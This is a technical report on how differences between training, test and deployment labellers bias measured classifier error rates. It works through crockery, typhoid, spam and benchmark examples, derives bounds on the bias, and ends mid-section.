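# How test error rates are biased when training and test labels come from different people

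## What an error rate on an official test set measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as photos, sentences or scanned pages into a fixed set of classes. Its developers usually train it on examples that people have labelled, then run it on a second labelled collection, the test set. The test error rate is the share of test examples for which the classifier's answer differs from the label, and researchers and buyers use it to compare classifiers. Any answer that differs from the test label counts as an error, but the people who supplied that label were often neither the people who labelled the training examples nor the people who will use the classifier.

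Suppose a company builds a classifier that sorts photos of crockery into cups and bowls. The team that labelled the training photos called anything without a handle a bowl. A different team labelled the 1,000 test photos and counted anything people drink from as a cup. The two rules give the same labels for mugs and salad bowls but different labels for handleless tea bowls, which appear in 60 of the test photos. The classifier has learned the first team's rule, so it labels all 60 "bowl", while the test labels are "cup". It also gets 40 ordinary photos wrong, so its test error rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. But the buyer is a second-hand shop whose staff file tea bowls under bowls. By the shop's definition, the classifier makes 40 mistakes, an error rate of 4%.

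Three labels are in play for the same kind of object. The training label is the one the model learned from. The official label is the one in the test set. The deployment label is the one that the people whose judgement counts in use would give, here the shop's staff. An item whose official and deployment labels differ is a disputed item, so the example has 60 of them. Write f(x) for the model's answer to item x, o for its official label and d for its deployment label. Then, over the n items of the test set:

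- measured error = (number of items with f(x) ≠ o) / n
- deployment error = (number of items with f(x) ≠ d) / n

Both formulas use the same items, so any difference between their results comes only from the labels. The measured error is too high in the crockery case, but other labels can make it too low.

### Where the labels come from

A labeller pool is the group of people (or, increasingly, models) who produced a set of labels, together with the instructions they worked under. The pool's labelling rule is how it decides which label to give an item. The rule may be written in a guideline or be pure habit, so the first crockery team could have followed a rule about handles without anyone writing it down.

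*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes three common ways to label a dataset. A single expert can label everything, which works for small collections but puts that person's leanings into every label. Larger projects often have two or three experts label each item, then adjudicate to settle on one answer, the "gold label". The cheapest option is to pay a crowd of workers, mostly non-experts, and have several of them label each item. The dataset's makers then either keep the majority label or combine the answers using a statistical model that estimates how reliable each worker is.

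Voting removes many slips. If each labeller independently gets one photo in ten wrong, the majority of three is wrong on about 2.8% of photos, and larger panels are wrong less often. Voting doesn't correct for a rule the labellers share. Every member of the second crockery team calls a tea bowl a cup, so adding more of them to the panel doesn't change the result. Adjudicators also apply rules of their own. Uma and colleagues show a photo from an image collection that has the gold label "street", though every crowd worker who saw it chose "inside city". Both labels are acceptable, but a classifier trained on the crowd's answers and tested on the gold ones would still be marked wrong for answering "inside city".

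### Three ways a test set can differ from use

The shop might find the 10% figure misleading for reasons unconnected with who labelled what. Its own photos may be dim phone snaps where the test photos came from a studio. Or its stock may be nine-tenths bowls where the test set is half and half. Statisticians put all such mismatches under the heading of dataset shift, and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sorted out its main forms after finding that different authors used one name for several things and several names for one. With x for the input and y for its label, the forms that matter here are these:

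| Mismatch | What changes | What stays the same | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | P(x), how common each kind of input is | P(y given x) | covariate shift, population shift |
| Class-frequency shift | P(y), how common each class is | P(x given y) | prior probability shift, target shift, prevalence shift, label shift |
| Posterior drift | P(y given x), the label a given input gets | P(x) | concept shift, concept drift, annotation shift |

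"Label shift" is one of several names for a change in class frequencies, as *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes, so the term can mislead anyone searching the literature for differences between labellers. The clearest name for those differences is "annotation shift", which Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) use in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. It means that the same image would tend to get a different label in each setting, for instance because two hospitals use slightly different grading scales or because trainees label in one and senior radiologists in the other. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds revised diagnostic criteria and outcome definitions to the causes, and ranks this kind of shift as the most severe.

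Annotation shift is harder to correct than a change in class frequencies. When only the class frequencies have changed, an analyst who knows the new ones can reweight the examples to match. For annotation shift, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed, and they think someone may have to relabel at least part of the data.

P(y given x) can change without anyone changing a labelling rule, so the formal definition of posterior drift needs some care. Suppose a photo is so blurred that cups and bowls produce it equally often. The probability that it shows a cup is 0.5 in a test set with equal numbers of cups and bowls, but 0.1 in a shop where one piece in ten is a cup and the rest are bowls. Scott (2018) works through the algebra in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*. The useful test for posterior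 drift is therefore whether the two pools of labellers would tend to label the same photo differently.

Scott defines posterior drift more narrowly. The inputs must stay the same, and the two sets of probabilities must rank all items in the same order, so if one pool is more likely to call the first of two photos a cup, the other pool must be too. Tea bowls break that condition, since the shop puts them with the salad bowls and the second team puts them with the mugs. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any change in the label given the input, and its main example is annotators who read the same sentence differently. The rest of this report is about posterior drift in this broader sense.

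Drift of this kind can look like a change in class frequencies. If the second team labelled 500 of the test photos as cups, the shop's staff would find only 440 among the same photos. Someone who saw only the two totals might conclude that the shop stocks fewer cups.

### Random and systematic label noise

The older way to describe bad labels is as label noise, which means that the recorded labels differ from the intended ones. Most research on label noise studies how noisy training labels affect a model. Frénay and Kabán, in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (2014), point out that noise also distorts estimates of how well a model performs, which is the concern here. In *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (2014), Frénay and Verleysen borrowed the standard classification of label noise from work on missing data. It groups noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends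 on.

In the simplest case, every photo is equally likely to be mislabelled. For example, a labeller might accidentally pick the wrong label for one photo in fifty, whatever the photo shows. Frénay and Verleysen call this "noisy completely at random". With two classes, it necessarily mislabels the same share of each.

The chance of a mistake may instead depend on the item's true class. They call this "noisy at random", a confusing name because the error rate differs between classes. Their example is a medical study in which doctors confirm the disease in patients by biopsy but check the healthy comparison group with a less accurate test, because a biopsy would be too invasive. Labels for the comparison group are therefore wrong more often. The labelling matrix describes such noise completely. It has one row for each true class and one column for each recorded label, and each cell gives the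 probability of that recorded label given that true class.

The most general case is "noisy not at random", where the chance of a mistake depends on the item itself as well as its class. For example, a mistake is more likely when the item resembles another class or is of a rare kind that the labeller has seldom seen.

If the shop's labels are the intended ones, the errors in the crockery test set can be described in three ways. Overall, 6% of the official labels are wrong. By class, 60 of the 560 bowls (10.7%) are labelled "cup", and no cup is labelled "bowl". By item, every tea bowl is labelled wrongly and every other item is labelled correctly. All three descriptions are true, but only the last would help anyone repair the test set or predict which models it will penalise. Frénay and Verleysen similarly warn that the average noise rate can be close to zero while errors are concentrated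 in one region of the data.

Two of their assumptions fit the crockery case badly. They treat labelling errors as independent, whereas labellers who share a rule make the same decision sixty times. They also assume that each item has a true class, which its label may not match. Calling the second team's "cup" label an error presumes that the shop is right about tea bowls, but the second team could equally call the shop's label an error.

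### When there is a correct label

Frénay and Verleysen list four sources of label noise, including subjective tasks, on which experts disagree. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to treating all such disagreement as noise. Plank uses "human label variation" for differences between labellers' plausible judgements, as when an item is ambiguous or has more than one right answer, and "errors" for differences caused by things like lapses of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that two views cannot both be right.

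A single true label makes sense for some questions, and Plank gives the examples of what the capital of Italy is and whether a photo contains a bird. It makes less sense for whether a comment is toxic. Textbooks define data reliability as labels following a given standard, and Plank asks "which standard?"

Castro and colleagues offer a test that helps with part of this, which is to ask whether the label could change if someone edited the image before the labeller saw it. Editing a photo of a skin lesion could not change a laboratory's biopsy result, which comes from the tissue, but it could change a dermatologist's label of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" read off the photo. The biopsy result is therefore a standard independent of anyone's reading of the photo, and labellers who contradict it are mistaken, up to the accuracy of the laboratory. A model trained on labels read off the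 image learns to reproduce one particular labelling process. The test doesn't settle everything, because people also read "bird" off the image but hardly ever disagree about it, and near-universal agreement can serve as the standard when there is no external fact.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put both situations into one model, taken from survey research, where statisticians have long treated an answer as a true value plus error. On an underlying scale of judgement, before anyone picks a category:

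response = truth + item difficulty + labeller tendency + situation

A label may be wrong because the photo is blurred, because the labeller is careless in general, or because it is late on a Friday. For tasks such as reading handwritten digits, "truth" is one value per item that all labellers are trying to give. For tasks such as judging offensiveness, Chew and colleagues let each labeller have their own truth for an item, made up of a shared part and a stable personal deviation. With a shared truth, an error is a departure from the consensus, whereas with individual truths it is a label that the same person would reject on looking again. A member of the second crockery team who reviewed the test photos two months later would stand by "cup" for the tea bowls but would correct a mug labelled "bowl".

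More careful labelling cannot settle whether a tea bowl is really a cup. The shop can decide whose label counts, based on what the classifier is for. The label should follow the usage of whoever searches the catalogue, whether staff or customers, and customers may well agree with the second team. The deployment error has no definite value until somebody chooses the deployment label.

### Agreement coefficients

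When two pools have labelled the same items, the percentage on which they agree can make their labels look more reliable than they are. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page, gives the example of one observer who answers "no" to 80 of 100 cases and another who answers "no" to all 100 without looking at any. They agree on 80% of cases.

Agreement coefficients subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for which Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), give the formula

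κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. This chance level, called expected agreement, is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their usual proportion of each class.

For the crockery test set, the official labels are 500 cups and 500 bowls, and the shop's are 440 cups and 560 bowls. They agree on 940 of the 1,000 photos, so observed agreement is 0.94. Both labels would be "cup" by chance with probability 0.50 × 0.44 = 0.22 and both "bowl" with probability 0.50 × 0.56 = 0.28, so expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. On the rule-of-thumb scale that the York page reproduces, anything above 0.80 is "very good". Yet the 60 photos on which the labels disagree account for the difference between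 the measured error of 10% and the deployment error of 4%.

Kappa also depends on class frequencies. Suppose the test set had only 100 official cups, of which the shop would call 60 bowls. Observed agreement would still be 0.94 because the number of disputed photos is the same, but expected agreement would rise to 0.868 and kappa would drop to about 0.55, or "moderate". Krippendorff's alpha, the other commonly used coefficient, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and lets the analyst count some disagreements as worse than others.

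Most published agreement coefficients compare labellers within one pool. Artstein and Poesio warn that such agreement cannot prove the labels valid, since two observers may share a prejudice. The members of the second crockery team always agree with one another on tea bowls, so a coefficient calculated within that team would not show the shop that 60 photos are in dispute.

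## Calculating how far test labels can move an error rate

If the crockery classifier had called the 60 tea bowls cups and made the same 40 other mistakes, its error rate would have been 4% as measured and 10% in deployment, the reverse of the original result. The number of disputed items limits the size of the bias, and the model's answers to them determine its direction.

### The identity and its bounds

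Write M for the measured error, E for the deployment error and q for the share of the n test items that are disputed. On an undisputed item the official and deployment labels are the same, so a wrong answer is an error by both and a right answer is an error by neither. These items add equally to M and E, and they cancel when one is subtracted from the other. That leaves the disputed items, where the model can do one of three things:

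- It gives the deployment label. This is a measured error but not a deployment error, so it adds 1/n to M − E.
- It gives the official label. This is a deployment error but not a measured error, so it takes 1/n away.
- It gives some other label, which can happen only with three or more classes. This is an error by both labels and changes nothing.

Let a be the share of disputed items on which the model gives the deployment label, and b the share on which it gives the official label. Adding up the items gives

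M − E = q × (a − b)

For the crockery classifier, q is 0.06, a is 1 and b is 0, so the bias is 6 percentage points. The identity follows from counting, so it holds for any model and any number of classes, even if neither label is true. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* takes the stricter view that when two labellers give conflicting labels, at least one of them must be incorrect. The identity requires only the weaker fact that a model's answer cannot match both labels.

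Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, M and E can never differ by more than q. A test set with 3% disputed items can't shift anyone's error rate by more than 3 points. There is a second limit as well. Every disputed item is an error by at least one of the two labels, so M and E together must come to at least q. Combining the two limits gives

|E − q| ≤ M ≤ E + q

If a model has a measured error of 1% on a test set where 6% of the items are disputed, the lower limit on its deployment error is 5%, because it could only have scored so well by giving the official label on nearly all the disputed items.

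The table shows the range for a two-class model with a deployment error of 5% and 8% of the items in dispute.

| Share of disputed items on which the model gives the deployment label | Measured error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13.0% |
| 95% | 12.2% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 37.5% | 3.0% |

The bottom row gives the lowest possible figure, because all of the model's deployment errors in that row fall on disputed items. With two classes, the measured error is correct when the model gives the deployment label on exactly half of the disputed items, too high when it does so on more than half, and too low when it does so on fewer.

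The actual bias is often much smaller than the bound. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), an independent labeller labelled the test items for a classifier called Laya, whose training and original test labels came from the same generator. On one set of 224 items, the two labellings agreed 97.3% of the time, so Laya's accuracy could differ by at most 2.7 points between them. The two accuracy figures were 90.2% and 89.6%. Across all the held-out items, the labellers differed on 37, or about 3.5%. Laya's accuracy was 86.9% by the original labels and 88.0% when a match with either labeller counted as correct. These figures imply that Laya gave the original label on about 22 of the 37 items and the independent labeller's on about 12. By the identity, its error rate was about one point lower by the original labels than by the independent labeller's.

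Some other test sets have a much larger q. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels are wrong in one part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images picked because models fail on them. A bound of 39 points is too loose to be much use. Anyone who doesn't know q for their own test set can estimate it by having a sample relabelled.

### If the disputes are random

The identity needs a and b, which a tester usually doesn't know. One assumption supplies them. Suppose there are two classes and the disputes strike at random, so that the model is as accurate on disputed items as on the rest, judged by the deployment labels. It then gives the deployment label on a share 1 − E of the disputed items. With only two classes, it gives the official label on the remaining share E. So a − b = 1 − 2E, and

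M = E + q(1 − 2E)

If E = 5% and q = 8%, a test set of 1,000 items has 920 undisputed items and 80 disputed ones. The model makes 46 errors on the undisputed items. On the disputed items it gives the deployment label 76 times, and all 76 are scored as errors. The total is 122 errors, so the measured error rate is 12.2%. The people using the model would accept more than half of the answers scored as errors.

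Under this assumption, the bias is upwards for any model that is right more than half the time. Differences between models shrink because they are multiplied by 1 − 2q, but the models keep their order as long as q is below one half. A model with a deployment error of 6% would measure 13.0% and still rank behind the one that measured 12.2%. With more than two classes, the bias is slightly larger because a wrong answer seldom matches the official label. With ten classes and wrong answers spread evenly over them, the model that measured 12.2% would measure 12.6%.

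The direction is less certain when the people scoring a model make one kind of mistake more than the other. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) deals with human graders who look at a model's answer and judge whether it is correct. If the model's true accuracy is θ, and graders accept a share s of its right answers and a share α of its wrong ones, then

measured accuracy = sθ + α(1 − θ)

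When graders misjudge right and wrong answers equally often, this reduces to the formula for M. But suppose they accept 99% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time then scores 91.1%, because the graders accept more wrong answers than they reject right ones, even though the model gives few wrong answers.

Disputes also tend to cluster on certain items. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) relates a model's error on noisy labels to its error on clean ones through a covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For two classes the relation works out as

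M = E + q(1 − 2E) + 2 Cov(g, η)

g is the probability that the model's answer on an item matches the deployment label, and η is the probability that the item's official label differs from the deployment label. If blurred photos are hard for both the model and the official labellers, g is low where η is high, so their covariance is negative and the measured error falls below the 12.2% of the example. A covariance of −0.036 would lower it to the true 5%, and a more negative covariance would make the measured error too low.

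### How many noisy test items replace a clean one

A larger test set can make up for random labelling errors. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculate how many noisy test items are worth, on average, one perfectly labelled item. They assume that the labeller's mislabelling rate is known and that the labeller and the classifier are statistically independent. They report that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates.

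The formula for M gives one way to calculate such a number. Solving it for E gives

E = (M − q) / (1 − 2q)

which turns the measured 12.2% back into 5%. The price is precision. An error rate measured on n items has a sampling variance of M(1 − M)/n, and dividing by 1 − 2q multiplies that variance by 1/(1 − 2q)². A clean test set of the same size would give a variance of E(1 − E)/n. Dividing one by the other gives

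noisy items per clean item = M(1 − M) / [(1 − 2q)² × E(1 − E)]

If 8% of the noisy labels are wrong, a clean test item is worth 1.7 noisy ones when the model's true error rate is 20%, 3.2 when it is 5%, and 11.5 when it is 1%. If a carefully checked label costs five times as much as a quick one, quick labels are better value for testing a model with a 5% error rate, but careful labels are better value when the error rate is 1%.

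None of this works if the labeller's errors are correlated with the classifier's. Even if the second crockery team labelled a million photos, the tea bowls would still make up 6% of them and still count against the classifier. For correlated errors, Lam and Stork derive an upper and a lower bound on the true error instead of a single estimate. The identity also gives bounds, since E must lie between |M − q| and M + q. If the measured error is 12.2% and 8% of items are in dispute, the deployment error could be anywhere from 4.2% to 20.2%, and more test items of the same sort won't narrow that range.

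### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. They compare it with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease, but the reference may itself be wrong. They usually report the test's sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, which is the share of people without the disease who test negative.

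Blood culture is the usual reference test for typhoid. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) collected 413 comparisons in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, and 234 of them used it as the reference. Culture is rarely positive in someone who doesn't have typhoid, but in most clinics it misses about half the cases. To show how this affects the measured accuracy of a new test, they gave an example in which 20% of patients have typhoid, culture has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 100%, and the new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%.

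Among 1,000 such patients, 200 have typhoid. The new test misses 40 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, so its true error rate is 12%. Culture finds 100 of the 200 cases, and the 100 it misses are the disputed items. The measured error rate depends on whether the new test tends to miss the same patients as culture, which might happen if both are less sensitive when there are few bacteria in the blood. Storey and colleagues compare two cases, one where the tests' errors are independent and one where they have a correlation of 0.4 among the typhoid patients. The patient counts and error rates in the table follow from their figures.

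| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Typhoid patients found by culture whom the new test flags | 80 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Typhoid patients missed by culture whom the new test flags | 80 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Apparent sensitivity (truly 80%) | 80% | 96% |
| Apparent specificity (truly 90%) | 82.2% | 84.0% |
| Measured error (truly 12%) | 18.0% | 14.8% |

The identity accounts for both error rates. With independent errors, the new test is right on 80 of the disputed patients and repeats culture's mistake on 20, which adds 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20), or 6 points, to the apparent error rate. With correlated errors, the split is 64 to 36, which adds 2.8 points. In the correlated case, the apparent sensitivity is 16 points too high, which makes the test look better than it is, while the overall error rate still makes it look worse.

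The formula E + q(1 − 2E) would have predicted 19.6% for the independent case, but the actual figure is 18%. The prediction is too high because all the disputed patients have typhoid, and the new test is wrong about 20% of typhoid patients but only 12% of patients overall. When all the disputes fall in one class, the E in brackets should be the model's error rate in that class. The bias is also limited when that class is rare. If only 5% of patients had typhoid, culture would miss 2.5% of all patients, so the error rate couldn't be off by more than 2.5 percentage points.

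Medicine has standard corrections for imperfect references. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* explains that they require a reference of known accuracy whose errors are independent of the new test's errors among people with the same disease status. Applying such a correction to the correlated column above would give a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 94% and an error rate of 5.6%. The true error rate is 12%, so the corrected rate is further off than the uncorrected 14.8%.

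A simulation in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows how far correlated errors can move a measured error rate. The classifier is truly 80% accurate and the reference is 90% accurate. When their errors are independent, the classifier appears to be 74% accurate, as the formula predicts. When every mistake in the reference falls on a case the classifier also gets wrong, the classifier appears to be 90% accurate. The measured error is then 10 points below the true one, which is the most the bound allows. Foody also tested a coin-tossing classifier against a reference with 30% correlated errors. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which should be 0 for guessing, reached up to 0.65. By the identity, its apparent accuracy would be 80%.

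These are constructed extremes, and nobody can read the correlation off a test result, so it helps to know where the reference came from. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of programs that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the program received, and in one more it was unclear. If a lesion doesn't show on an X-ray, the dentist and the program both miss it, and the study counts the program's answer as correct. Hiding the program's output from the dentist doesn't prevent this. The reference has to draw on information the program didn't have, such as a three-dimensional scan or a tissue sample.

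Alkhattab and Bokhary give two results as an illustration. A commercial program had a sensitivity of 92.3% when measured against labels from people who read the same X-rays. In another study, a program from the same product family had a sensitivity of 47.9% when measured against three-dimensional scans that specialists read without seeing the program's results. The studies used different patients and the first covered only 60 teeth, so the difference in reference labels doesn't explain the whole gap.

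Independent errors can also matter a lot. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, compared two readings of the same brain-wave recordings from emergency patients, one by a specialist who knew the patient's history and one by specialists who didn't. They used the informed reading as the reference and assumed that all errors were independent given the patient's condition. If the informed reading was perfect, the uninformed reading had an estimated specificity of 64%. If the informed specialist missed 10% of abnormal recordings and called 2% of normal ones abnormal, the estimate rose to 81%. Most of these patients had abnormal recordings, so missing even a small share of them meant that a large part of the recordings labeled normal were actually abnormal.

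### How a change of labels can reverse a ranking

A buyer may care less about the exact error rate than about which of two models is better. Suppose a two-class test set has 10,000 items, of which 800 are disputed. Models A and B each make 280 errors on the undisputed items. On the disputed items, A gives the official label 720 times and the deployment label 80 times, while B does the reverse.

| | Errors on undisputed items | Measured errors on disputed items | Measured error | Deployment errors on disputed items | Deployment error |
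|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 280 | 80 | 3.6% | 720 | 10.0% |
| Model B | 280 | 720 | 10.0% | 80 | 3.6% |

Model A's error rate is 6.4 points lower than the other model's on the benchmark but 6.4 points higher in use. The two models are equally good at everything the labellers agree on and differ only in whose rule they follow, which may depend on who labelled their training data.

Each model's error rate can be biased by up to q in either direction, so a change of labels can move the gap between two models by up to 2q, or 16 points here. The change therefore cannot reverse a lead larger than 2q. It may not reverse a smaller lead either, because items on which both models give the same answer cannot affect the gap. Buyers who want to know which model better fits their own definition need to relabel only the items on which the models differ.

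*Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) examines a case where the best filters make fewer mistakes than the people whose labels are used to score them. If a filter's true error rate is E and a fraction q of the test labels are wrong, its measured error rate can fall anywhere from |E − q| to E + q. Suppose 6% of the labels are wrong. A filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could then measure between 5.5% and 6.5%, and one with a true error rate of 1.0% between 5.0% and 7.0%. Because these ranges overlap, the filter with twice as many real errors could have the lower measured error rate.

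Cormack and Kołcz tested 17 filters on 80,476 emails that each had three labels. One label came from the organisers of the TREC evaluations, who followed a written definition of spam, and the other two came from volunteers on the web. The filters were trained on one set of volunteer labels, and the other set was kept for scoring. The two volunteer sets disagreed on 10% of the messages. If each volunteer label is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, the two labels for a message disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this to 10% gives an e slightly above 5%.

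The best filter had an error rate of 6.76% measured against the volunteers' labels and 1.82% measured against the organisers'. Cormack and Kołcz then used the spare volunteer labels to decide between the filter and the organisers on the messages where they disagreed. Even quite unreliable labels will match the more accurate side more often, as long as their errors are independent and they are right more often than chance. The volunteers agreed significantly more often with the filter. So the filter, although trained on labels with 5% errors, was more accurate than the organisers' careful labels, and 1.82% was better read as an upper bound on its error rate than as an estimate.

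That conclusion depends on what counts as correct. The volunteers called 59.6% of the messages spam and the organisers 57.5%. This difference is too large to be chance and suggests that the two groups defined spam differently. Cormack and Kołcz take the majority opinion of the volunteers' population as the truth. But the filter had learned from volunteers and was judged by volunteers, so part of its advantage may come from sharing their definition of spam. Some of its answers would be mistakes by the organisers' definition.

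Cormack and Kołcz also built a fourth set of labels by combining the filters' outputs, and the best filter's error against these labels was only 0.85%. They mention the risk of "group think", since all the filters read the same text and may make the same mistakes. The 0.85% could well be too low. Lehner, at the research organisation MITRE, estimates how reliable experts are from how often they agree with each other, for cases where the experts are less accurate than the system they are rating. This method would overestimate the reliability of raters who share a labelling rule.

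Changing the labels produced no statistically significant reversals in the filters' ranking by error rate. Rankings were less stable on another measure, the probability that a filter gives a random spam message a higher score than a random legitimate one. The best filter also ranked first on this measure under the labels built from the filters, but it ranked ninth of 17 under the organisers' labels.

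### When opinion within each pool is divided

So far, each item has had one official label and one deployment label. But people in the same pool disagree on questions such as whether a comment is offensive, and the way a test set combines their answers changes the error rate a great deal.

Suppose that for every comment in a test set, 60% of pool 1 would say "yes, offensive" and 40% of pool 2 would. A model trained on pool 1 does best by always answering "yes". If we score it against the vote of one randomly chosen member of pool 1, it errs 40% of the time, and no model could do better, because 40% of the votes are "no". If the vote comes from pool 2 instead, the model errs 60% of the time, an increase of 20 percentage points.

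Now let the test set keep only the majority label of a very large panel. Pool 1's label is "yes" for every comment and pool 2's is "no", so the model's error is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. Nobody has changed their mind, and the model's answers are the same. The vote has turned a modest difference of opinion into total disagreement. Smaller panels fall in between:

| Official label | Error when pool 1 labels the test | Error when pool 2 labels the test |
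|---|---|---|
| One person's vote | 40% | 60% |
| Majority of 5 people | 32% | 68% |
| Majority of 101 people | 2% | 98% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 0% | 100% |

A larger panel gives a steadier label, but in this case it also makes the measured error more sensitive to who was on the panel.

The identity still applies if the official and deployment labels are single votes from different pools, but the disputed share then includes disagreement within each pool. The two labels differ with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, while two votes from within pool 1 already differ 48% of the time. Most of the disagreement would therefore exist even if both labels came from the same people, and the bound of 52 points is far above the actual bias of 20. A comparison of single votes across two pools should also include comparisons within each pool, to avoid mistaking divided opinion within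 a pool for a difference between the pools.

An error rate measured against single votes also has a floor that doesn't depend on the model, such as the 40% above. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates this floor for GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled with the emotions they express. It finds that at least about a third of the models' error is irreducible because the labellers disagree, though the exact share depends heavily on the estimation method.

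## Testing on labellers who did not label the training data

A test understates a model's error when the model gives the official label on most of the disputed items. This is most likely when the people who made the official labels also labelled the training data. If the second crockery team had labelled the training photos as well as the test photos, the classifier would have learned to call tea bowls cups. This is the reversed case, with a measured error of 4% and a deployment error of 10%.

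The same team also makes slips, which push the other way. If its members accidentally pick the wrong label for 2% of the test photos, a good classifier won't repeat those slips, because nothing in the photos predicts them. The test counts its answers on those photos as errors. Let r be the share of test items with a random slip and s the share on which the pool follows a rule that the users reject. If the model has learned the rule and its other mistakes fall elsewhere, the identity for the bias becomes

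M − E = r − s

If 2% of the labels are slips and 6% of the photos show tea bowls, the measured error is 6% and the deployment error is 10%. If several team members voted on each photo, the slips would disappear and the measured error would fall to 4%, which is further from the deployment error.

### When wrong training labels change the best answer

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, work out when wrong training labels change what the best possible classifier would answer. Take two classes, cup and bowl, and a photo that the users would call a cup with probability p. Let u be the chance that the training labellers call such a photo a bowl when it shows a cup, and v the chance that they call it a cup when it shows a bowl. The probability that its training label is "cup" is then

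p′ = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v

The best classifier for the users answers "cup" when p is at least one half, and the best classifier for the training labels does so when p′ is at least one half. They agree if p and p′ fall on the same side of one half. Rearranging the formula shows when that happens:

2p′ − 1 = (2p − 1)(1 − u − v) + (v − u)

If labellers mistake cups for bowls as often as bowls for cups, the last term is zero. If they are also wrong less than half the time, p′ is on the same side of 1/2 as p, so the best answer doesn't change. This holds even if some photos are much harder than others, provided both mistakes are equally likely on each photo.

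One-sided mistakes can change the best prediction, and unclear items are affected first. Suppose labellers mislabel 30% of cups as bowls but never mislabel a bowl as a cup. A blurred photo that shows a cup with probability 0.6 gets the label "cup" with probability only 0.42, so the best prediction of its label is now "bowl". A clear photo with p = 0.95 still gets the label "cup" about two times in three, so its best prediction doesn't change. In the extreme case of tea bowls, the shop calls none of them cups and the second team calls all of them cups, so p is 0 and p′ is 1. More training photos only increase the classifier's confidence in the team's answer.

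Even when the best answer is unchanged, a trained classifier may not always give it. Cannings and colleagues show that if every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong, a classifier's accuracy on true labels falls short of the best possible by at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its shortfall on noisy labels. At ρ = 30%, a classifier within one point of the best possible accuracy on noisy labels is within 2.5 points of the best on true labels.

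Two common methods, k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines, approach the best classifier as the data grow, under mild conditions. K-nearest neighbours takes a vote among the most similar training items, and support vector machines look for a boundary with a wide margin. Some other methods never reach the best classifier, however much data they have. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that fits a straight boundary, usually does not unless the classes are equally common.

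### How closely models copy wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They used confident learning, a method that compares each label with the probabilities a model gives to the classes and flags the least plausible labels. Five online workers then judged each flagged item, or each item in a sample of them for the largest collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it, which was the case for about half of the flagged labels. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3% across the collections and ranged from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to 10.1% in a set of quick sketches.

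In ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, the workers agreed on a label different from the original for 1,428 of 50,000 test images. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on those images alone. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned more of the original labellers' mistakes.

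Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of models on ImageNet essentially unchanged. After Northcutt and colleagues removed images with no agreed label, the 1,428 corrected images made up only 2.9% of the test set, so the correction couldn't change any model's error rate by more than 2.9 percentage points. They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of such images rose to about 9%.

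The way the images were found may also exaggerate the reversal. ResNet-50 supplied the probabilities used to flag images, and the workers judged whether the original label or the method's suggestion fitted each image. The corrected labels therefore tend to match ResNet-50's answers, which may favour it and similar models. ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second.

Reviewing every label avoids this problem. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes such a review of the standard test for document classifiers, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from the files of US tobacco companies. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo or invoice, but the collection's makers never published definitions of the labels. Larson and Leach wrote criteria, and seven students checked all the pages against them over about two years.

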